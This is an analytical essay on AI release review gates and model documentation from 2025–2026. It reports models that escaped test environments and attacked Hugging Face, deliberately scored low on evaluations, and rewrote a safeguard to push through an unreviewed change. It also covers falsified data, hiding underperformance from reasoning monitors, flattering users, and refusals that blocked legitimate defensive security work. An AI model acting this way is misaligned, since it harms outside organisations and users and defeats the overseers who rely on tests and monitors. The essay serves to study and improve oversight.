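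Fluent AI-written reasons probably make reviewers less critical, at least when the reviewers don't know the subject well. More persuasive reasons are also not always more useful. In the forecasting experiment, readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation by someone held accountable for their process, compared with 8.2% for someone held accountable for accuracy. The average improvement from each change was about the same, and the more persuasive writers were less accurate forecasters. The National Academies also cite research in which accountability made people more susceptible to plausible but wrong reasoning, so putting more pressure on a reviewer may not solve the problem.

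People wrote the explanations in the forecasting experiment, so applying its results to AI-written text is an inference. Reviewers might also be more suspicious of a record if they know a model wrote it. A review gate can rely less on the written record by having team members explain their main assumptions in person, without the document in front of them.

Reviewers can often run code as well as read it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs in which four AI models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its runs, so a reviewer who treated each submission as a success would have been wrong more than half the time.

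A company can also use AI models as reviewers, but it then needs to know how well they review. How often a model agrees with a human reviewer can be a misleading measure when bad cases are rare, because two graders that pass every item agree perfectly without catching any bad ones. In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement because both pass nearly everything. The graders therefore reach only 44% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

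Testing a model against known answers is better, but an ordinary sample contains too few defects. Jarmak considers a workload of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A typical sample of 100 would contain only 2, so one miss would cut the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. With 40 defects in the sample, one miss would change the rate by only 2.5 percentage points. The company would have to correct for the extra defects when estimating error rates across the workload. Human reviewers tested on the same sample might do better than in their normal work, since defects would no longer be rare.

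Even an accurate reviewer, human or AI, is of little use at a passive gate, so Jarmak recommends testing the gate as well. A company can submit a harmless change that the reviewer is sure to reject and check whether it goes live.

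## What release decisions since 2025 show

The people who made four release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic between April 2025 and September 2026 had launch dates to meet and competitors to worry about, unlike the volunteers in experiments. Outsiders know about these decisions mainly because the companies chose to describe them, so it matters who disclosed what and when.

### OpenAI approves a flattering model

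On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI explained the episode that May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before launch, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small share of users who got it in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought it felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody formally reported flattery as a problem. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for flattery. It launched the update because it gave the test and trial results more weight than a few testers' impressions.

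OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It suspected that a new training signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, was part of the cause. The trial measured much the same thing. People tend to like flattery, so a model that flatters users to earn good ratings will also do well in a trial of whether they approve. The trial was therefore poorly suited to catching flattery, which only the expert testers were likely to notice.

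The testers' doubts also had little influence. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and an odd personality could not block one. OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to stop, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the user trials looked good. It also planned to test for flattery, let volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates.

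OpenAI could reverse the mistaken approval within days because it ran the model on its own servers. By then the update had reached a very large number of people, and some may have acted on the model's answers.

### Anthropic keeps Mythos for selected users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it limited access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, more than 40 partners could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such models more widely once it had developed better safeguards.

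Anthropic published a 244-page system card on the same day. According to NCT, a small news site, the card disclosed that early versions of the model had escaped from secured test environments and had deliberately scored low on evaluations. Deliberately low scores are a serious problem for any review gate, because reviewers depend on tests to learn what a model can do.

A restricted release lets a company learn from real use while it can still cut off a partner who misuses the model. But Anthropic wrote in the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company deserves credit for being more cautious than its policy required, but it could also lift the restriction without meeting any condition in that policy.

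Defenders probably had only a short head start. Less than five months later, OpenAI broadly released a model that it rated at its highest level of cyberattack ability.

### Harm before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models hacked their way out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the timeline Willison compiled from published accounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the models gained administrative control of several Hugging Face computing clusters in under 13 hours.

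Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but did not know whose they were. According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found signs of an attack on their own systems and began cancelling the affected passwords and keys. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to help cancel more, learned that it had already done so, and only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible (Fortune, 2026).

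Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on OpenAI's technical report, which describes several earlier signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. Its agents had also got into the systems of other outside organisations.

A gate at public release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was using the models itself. OpenAI later ran tests and believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protection but had not applied it to its own tests.

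Testing before release is one of the riskier uses of a model, because testers switch off refusals and filters, set the model very hard tasks and give it good tools. Organisations other than OpenAI have also had trouble with this. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that two outside testers had found more cases of models trying, sometimes successfully, to break into other organisations' systems. One of the testers, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Limiting which customers get a model, as Anthropic does, would not reduce this risk, since testers have to use the model before any customer does.

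OpenAI then added review gates inside the company. A new model based on Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing for release, must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it as a coding agent. These tests check whether it stays within its instructions and is honest about what it did. After it passes, only some staff can use it at first. OpenAI also monitors all internal work in which such a model uses tools, and the monitoring system can alert someone who can stop the work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company paused any work that didn't yet comply with the new rules.

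These changes close much of the gap between internal use and public release, at least on paper, but OpenAI made them only after its models had attacked another company.

### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

The Hugging Face incident shaped the release of GPT-6 Astra, although Astra was not involved in it. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it made its systems more secure. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra. In August it announced that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack ability, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it.

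The evidence for this was strong, although not all of it agreed. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data, so its staff built another test from flaws that became public later. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also had the model attack a widely used web browser and an operating system in a laboratory, and it broke into both without hints.

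Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns hardened targets. OpenAI chose the higher rating even though it could have used that result to argue for the lower one, which would have required fewer safeguards.

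Staff then wrote a Safeguards Report, and OpenAI published a summary of it in the system card. The report covers the risk that somebody uses Astra for an attack and the risk that Astra carries one out without anybody asking. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation partly on this report, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The card doesn't quote the recommendation or mention whether anyone on the group disagreed.

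OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with conditions. An automated monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions while it works for customers and can pause or end a task. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to admit more people through Daybreak Blue, a program for security specialists whose identity it has verified.

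These conditions block a lot of legitimate work. A defender who finds a possible flaw often wants to know whether an attacker could exploit it. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it wanted in the long run.

Fortune (2026) reported one consequence of this kind of false refusal. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help while responding to the attack in July, but they refused because the work looked like hacking. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead. The case for checking identities in advance seems strong, because nobody has time to apply for access during an attack.

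### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards would be enough. It is hard to establish whether the company complied.

OpenAI says it "delayed parts of" Astra's development, first in response to the Hugging Face incident, before it thought the model might be Critical. It never stopped all work on Astra. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, it formally rated Astra as Critical and published a description of the safeguards such a model needs.

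OpenAI can argue that it kept the rule. It specified its requirements before it restarted the run, and the framework doesn't require it to publish them first. It also hadn't yet rated the model as Critical. But this argument depends on when OpenAI chose to make the rating official. If a company is allowed to keep developing a model that "might" be Critical, it can delay a halt by taking longer to decide. The rule would be harder to get around if it applied as soon as OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level.

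The description of 1 September is also too general to serve as a standard. It requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" attackers from misusing the model and that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures show that the new model is better, but without a pass mark nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it is good enough.

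Other evidence in the card does support the decision. Four private companies tried to find a way past the safeguards that would leave the model's abilities intact, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. Their results are useful evidence, but they don't independently confirm that the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI wrote the criteria. OpenAI's automated search did find new tricks that got the model to help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

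### The "most aligned" model

On its launch page, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model". In one of the tests behind this claim, staff gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train Astra on anything built to match the test.

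OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real tasks from its employees' coding work, letting each model take over at the last step. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's as serious misbehavior, meaning actions the user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked for an emergency change that nobody had reviewed, and a safeguard blocked it. Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception and tried to push the change through.

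Britain's AISI also tested Astra before its release. It put the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500. In many runs it asked for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after getting only an automated reply.

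OpenAI reported these results in the system card on launch day, without comparable figures for older models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published 25 days later, found that Astra had carried out such attacks more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much higher rate than the 12 per cent in the system card, so the increase over older models is clearer than its size.

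OpenAI's claim and AISI's result can both be true, because a model can behave better than its predecessor on most tests and worse on one. But the two tests are quite similar. In both, a model fails at a hard hacking exercise and could resort to improper means. Astra passed the test that OpenAI had modelled on the last accident and failed the one that AISI had built around a somewhat different opportunity to misbehave. A company will naturally check whether it has fixed the fault that embarrassed it, so a review gate also needs tests from people with other concerns.

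Nobody knows how Astra would behave outside a simulation. After the accidents in July, AISI used another AI model to simulate everything that Astra did in these exercises, so that no real system could be harmed. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. But Astra often suspected that its surroundings were fake, and sometimes pointed out the mistakes that gave them away. If Astra attacked only targets it knew were imaginary, it would be much less worrying than the raw count suggests. Robert Kirk, who leads the AISI team, was still concerned because Astra also attacked "targets it stated were real", Jackson reported.

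Suspicion of this kind also makes good results less convincing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long Astra was allowed to think, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and Astra so often mentioned the possibility of a test.

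Astra was also harder to monitor than earlier models. Developers look for problems partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. When testers told GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a test and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught it nearly every time. With Astra, the same monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's launch-day summary, lists this among the seven most important things to know about the release.

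This weakens OpenAI's other evidence. The monitor flagged half as many serious problems in the replayed coding work, but it relied partly on the model's written reasoning, so some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less there. However, the monitor also had access to the model's actions, where most serious misbehavior should be visible. Transformer read the whole card as a worrying picture of a powerful model that researchers can't understand or confidently control.

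OpenAI went ahead because it judged that better behavior outweighed worse monitoring. That judgment is defensible, but the harder a model is to monitor, the less a company can trust its own evidence that the model behaves well.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card, adding that the lack of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. OpenAI deserves credit for keeping a dated log of such corrections, but the caveat would have been more useful to readers, and perhaps to whoever approved the release, if the card had included it at launch.

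### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it honestly reported what it had done. It was also willing to go beyond a request without checking with the user. Overstepping and dishonest reporting are more dangerous together, because a person can usually correct an agent that oversteps if it admits what it did.

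In 2025 OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o because users liked the model. It then promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and in 2026 it blocked a launch partly because of deception. Outsiders can't tell whether the promise caused that decision. The Hugging Face incident and the attention it drew may have mattered more.

OpenAI seems to have judged GPT-6.1 largely by comparing it with the previous model. This standard is easy to apply and hard to dispute, since a team can't easily claim that a more deceptive model is an improvement. But it only keeps models from getting worse. A model as likely as GPT-6 Astra to attack outside targets in AISI's simulations would pass, even if that rate was already too high.

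Cancelling the release was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, whose conference for software developers was due to take place the next day. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson points to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so a stunt would have been expensive. But GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI was giving up an upgrade rather than its main product. It also planned to keep the same base model and train later versions of GPT-6 from it. Rejecting a model with no replacement would be a much harder test of the gate.

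### What a few decisions can prove

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 shows that OpenAI's review can stop a release that the company had planned and wanted. Nobody outside the company can tell from this one case how often a review changes the outcome, because they don't know how many models OpenAI approved over its advisers' objections or dropped without announcing it.

Companies choose much of what the public learns. OpenAI's framework promises an explanation only for major deployments, so a cancelled model may leave less of a public record than an approved one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, six days to investigate. They published 91 pages on what went wrong. The newsletter Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to make this much public. Even so, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue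 AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed matters that the company still hadn't disclosed. OpenAI has been slower to disclose other incidents. After its agents got into Australian government medical data, the company seems not to have told officials for weeks, according to Jackson.

Nobody can see what would have happened after the opposite decision. GPT-6.1 might have caused no harm, in which case cancelling it was a mistake that nobody will ever discover. Mythos might have been safe to sell to everyone in April. Of the four decisions, only the approval of GPT-4o proved clearly wrong, and only because ordinary users could see its fault within days. Faults in a model that hides what it does could take much longer to find.

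Bad test results are generally better evidence than good ones, because a model that detects signs of a test has a reason to behave well and seldom has one to behave badly. The evidence for cancelling GPT-6.1 was therefore probably stronger than the evidence for releasing GPT-6. However, AISI's simulations suggest that a model may also misbehave because it treats the scenario as unreal.

OpenAI could improve the evidence fairly easily. Its replay of employees' coding tasks was in effect a forecast that Astra would cause about half as many serious problems as GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own work. OpenAI monitors that work, so after a few months it could publish how many serious problems Astra had caused. If the forecast turned out to be badly wrong, that would be a reason to trust the next one less and to review the approval that relied on it.

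## What counts of documents and surveys of staff show

Four release decisions at two companies are too few to show what developers usually do. To find out, researchers have counted and graded the documents that companies publish with their models, and a few have interviewed the people who write or check them. Counting is a good way to find missing or half-empty records, but it is much less useful for finding out whether anyone read a complete record before approving a release.

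### What developers leave blank

On 1 October 2022 Hugging Face hosted 74,970 AI models, and 32,111 of them (about 43%) had a model card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, used keywords to check which standard sections those cards contained. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most models without cards had few users.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
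|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they had trained a model than how well it worked or where it failed. Effort probably explains a lot of this, since the training settings are already in the developer's code, while somebody has to look for limitations. In Hugging Face's own research, the limitations and intended uses were the hardest sections to write. The text of 542 of the 639 environmental sections exactly matched a model-building tool's template, so software apparently wrote those, and people may have written the other 97.

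Among the 100 most downloaded models, about 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model in a real product. A disclaimer is reasonable on software that anyone can download, but a reviewer can't use it to learn which faults the developer looked for.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether fuller model cards increase downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team uploaded the cards in two batches and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a comparison group. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as for the comparison models. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, while the comparison models showed no significant change.

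Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. In any case, downloads measure popularity. If someone read about a limitation and decided not to download the model, the card would have worked, but this would have counted as a failure in the experiment.

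By January 2026, 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They found safety information for 376 models (75%), but an acceptable use policy for only 106. The 75% isn't comparable with the 17% of cards that had a limitations section in 2022, because Chae and colleagues looked only at popular models and searched for a wide range of safety terms. Much of the safety information was a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, not based on any test or observed failure.

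More popular models did not have better documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much each developer wrote about safety and permitted use, and the developer's identity mattered far more. User demand therefore doesn't seem to be enough to get developers to write these records.

Some widely used products have no card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports a check of 14 image and video generators for information about child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card, and only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety. The other companies may have safeguards they haven't described, so this is evidence only about their records, not the safety of their products.

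### Test results are easier to find than reasons

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators, awarding one point for each specified fact a company disclosed. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The lower average is poor evidence that companies became more secretive. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues made some of the others stricter. Only 7 companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. To measure the overall change, someone would have to apply the old indicators to the new documents.

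Companies earned 69% of the available points for information about the release process, such as change logs and terms of use, but only 32% for risks and 37% for measures to reduce them. OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than most, with 60% for risks and 80% for measures to reduce them. No company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of safeguards.

None of the 100 indicators covers the company's reasons for releasing the model. A company gets one point for disclosing risk thresholds and another for having a body that reviews the model before deployment. But it could score 100 without naming an alternative it had rejected or explaining why it accepted the remaining risk. *Evaluation Cards* has a similar limit by design, since its format covers which results a developer reported but not whether a score is good enough for the intended use. To check for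 reasons, a person has to read the documents and follow the argument.

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) examined eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 was one of the clearest. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger protections that the threshold would have required. An outsider can challenge this decision because Anthropic stated both the uncertainty and its response.

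Meta's report on its model Muse Spark also had a clear structure. Meta described the likely chemical and biological risk without safeguards, then the safeguards, and then the risk it considered acceptable. By contrast, OpenAI summed up GPT-4o's risk as "medium" because that was its highest score in any category. Samadi worries that readers will remember such a label and forget how the company arrived at it. Google DeepMind reported in its short model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had reached no critical level, but put most of the argument in a separate report.

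Samadi's comparison is one person's reading, with no scoring rule that a second reader could apply, and all but one of the documents date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the more recent card for GPT-6 Astra has the same weakness, with many test results but little about why OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient.

Longer cards won't necessarily fix this. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 models from nine companies, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. Mitchell and colleagues originally proposed one or two pages. A front page stating the decision, the rejected alternatives and the assumptions most likely to be wrong would probably help a reviewer more than another hundred pages of results. *Audit Cards* (2025) calls for something similar for evaluations, namely a justification, the limitations and the assumptions.

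### Cards that came late or described another model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. By then, anyone with the Gemini app could use the model. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google also said it had already tested the model's safety.

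Elon Musk's company xAI took longer, launching Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card and later publishing one dated 20 August. In July, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not yet published the results.

Both companies may well have reviewed their models on time. A late card mainly hurts outsiders, who can't question the evidence while people are already using the model. Google's defence that its release was experimental would be stronger if the release had been a small trial, because the label doesn't limit the harm if everybody can join. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so similar delays would now be harder to defend.

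OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, raised a different problem. The system card OpenAI published at the time covered a sibling model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, instead. Pro versions generally use more computing power on each question, which can make them more capable. The tests of Thinking might still be good enough evidence for Pro, but somebody would have to argue that the extra computing power didn't take Pro across a threshold. A design justification is the natural place for that argument. Under SB 53, the developer largely decides whether such a model needs its own report.

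A safety document published on time and under the right model name may still describe a different version of the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared the safety documents of nine companies with the models those companies offered to software developers. Seven companies published numerical safety results, and six compared them with results for earlier versions. Only Anthropic identified the tested version by a fixed name that customers could also request, but some of its results came from other internal versions.

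OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while developers could request a version dated 7 August 2025. Abraham and Bucknall could not tell from the card whether these were the same model. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model in service was the one it had tested.

Abraham and Bucknall saw only public information, and one person assigned all the scores, although a colleague checked the evidence. The companies may know internally exactly which version they tested. If so, publishing that information should take little effort. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a changed model gets a different label. For now, outsiders can't easily run their own tests instead, because six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid comparison tests or could plausibly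 be used to forbid them.

### What happens when a law requires the document

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is close to a review gate that relies on documents. An employer may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify applicants.

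According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), auditors must report an "impact ratio", which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.2 would satisfy it as long as the employer published the number, although the employer could still be breaking other laws against discrimination. The law gives nobody the authority to reject a tool because of what its audit shows, so the gate requires only that the document exist.

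Few employers seem to have published an audit report. In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every 20 employers. Only 13 employers had posted the notice for applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use any such software. Others may use it but believe that their recruiters have enough say for the law not to apply, and the law leaves that judgment to the employer. An employer could also commission an audit, dislike the result, and stop using the tool or give it a smaller role. If that happens often, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. The students could not tell any of these employers apart from one that was ignoring the law.

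The audits are also hard to find. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 and reported extensive difficulties in locating them and extracting the information, and an ordinary job applicant is unlikely to make the same effort.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it failed to define key terms clearly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also doesn't specify whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring decision, including the people involved. The choice can matter a great deal because, if recruiters look only at the ten applicants the software ranks highest, a small bias in the ranking could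 decide who gets an interview.

The city's checks have not made up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) attributes this partly to poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

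Complaints are also a poor way to find violations here, because applicants seldom know that software ranked them. The city could require every large employer to file a short declaration, even if only to state that it uses no such tool and why the law doesn't apply. A missing declaration would then clearly be a breach, and inspectors could check the truth of a random sample of those filed.

### Who writes the records, and with what time and reward

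Writing a model card doesn't take long if the facts are at hand. The Hugging Face employee in Liang and colleagues' experiment took about 40 minutes to write each card, and the cards averaged almost 600 words. But the employee was a specialist writing about popular models, without running new tests or getting several departments to agree on the text.

Large companies need more time to collect information from different teams and decide what to release, so Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to prepare their transparency reports, and up to two more on request. One company declined because its team was too busy. After seeing their draft scores, the others clarified or corrected an average of 19 answers each, and the average score rose by about 10 points. Some gaps in published documents therefore concern facts that the company already knows and will share if asked, and an internal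 reviewer is in a good position to ask for them.

The rewards for a good record are modest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. An individual engineer may have even less to gain, because the benefit often goes to someone else.

Interviews with the people who fill in these forms are scarcer than counts of the forms. In 2022 Heger and colleagues published interviews with 14 machine-learning practitioners at one large technology company about how they documented their data. Most of the work was ad hoc, and practitioners wanted forms that fitted into the tools they already used. They also often didn't see how the questions related to responsible AI. This is limited evidence about release gates, because the sample was small, came from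 one company, and was asked about datasets rather than release decisions. Still, people who don't know what a question is for will probably answer it badly, so a gate's reviewers should tell the team how they plan to use each answer.

### Faster reviews at Meta and OpenAI

In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, along with any requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still rely on people for new or complicated problems.

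Meta's defence is sensible in principle, because it lets reviewers concentrate on difficult cases. But identifying those cases depends on a questionnaire answered by the team that wants to launch, and that team won't report a risk it hasn't noticed.

Meta could check this by having people review a random sample of the automated approvals. If they examined 200 and would have refused none, Meta could be fairly confident that the share of bad approvals was below about 1.5%. That might be good enough for minor changes to an app, but Meta would need a much larger sample of changes that could seriously hurt children.

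In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

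Both sides could be right, because automation lets a company run its existing tests much faster, but people looking for a fault nobody has thought of still need time. The people who spoke to the Financial Times were not a random sample of testers, but later evidence from OpenAI itself gives the complaint some support. Apollo Research put little weight on its own GPT-6 Astra results in 2026, partly because it had only three days for testing.

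The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team is partly about what counts as disbanding it. The team assessed catastrophic risks, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken it up at the end of July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, which TNW later admitted was a mistake. OpenAI then told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated the article on 18 August. According to TNW, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks.

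This arrangement has advantages. Specialists who work beside the engineers will often know more about a model than a central team does, and a central team can end up recording warnings that nobody acts on. But reviewers who work in the teams that build the model are less independent of it. If each specialist covers one risk, perhaps only Jain will see how the risks combine, for example in a model that is good at both hacking and AI research. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led preparedness since February, moved to the narrower subject of self-improving AI.

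Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favor of products. Leike left in 2024 for Anthropic, a competitor, so he may have little first-hand knowledge of the 2026 changes. OpenAI's later conduct is probably better evidence. After the reorganization it rated Astra as Critical and cancelled GPT-6.1, so it could still act on bad results. It might have acted sooner, or more often, if a single team had been in charge.

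People who speak to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues, but many unhappy employees keep quiet to protect their jobs or their shares, so it is hard to know whether press reports overstate or understate discontent. A company could get better evidence from an anonymous survey of everyone who took part in a review, including those who have since left. It could ask when they received the evidence, how long they had to examine it, and whether they thought a refusal was still possible. An outside auditor could compare the answers with the dates in the internal files and with the published card. Anthropic already commissions a yearly check of whether it followed its procedures, and could add these questions to it at little cost.

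## How approvals go out of date when the system changes

An approval can go out of date even if the company reviewed the system carefully and recorded its reasons honestly. The developer may update the model, someone may change the system's tools, permissions or users, the world around it may change, or better testing may reveal that the original evidence was too weak. A single re-review rule is unlikely to catch all four, because a company knows when it updates its own model but isn't notified when its customers start to behave differently.

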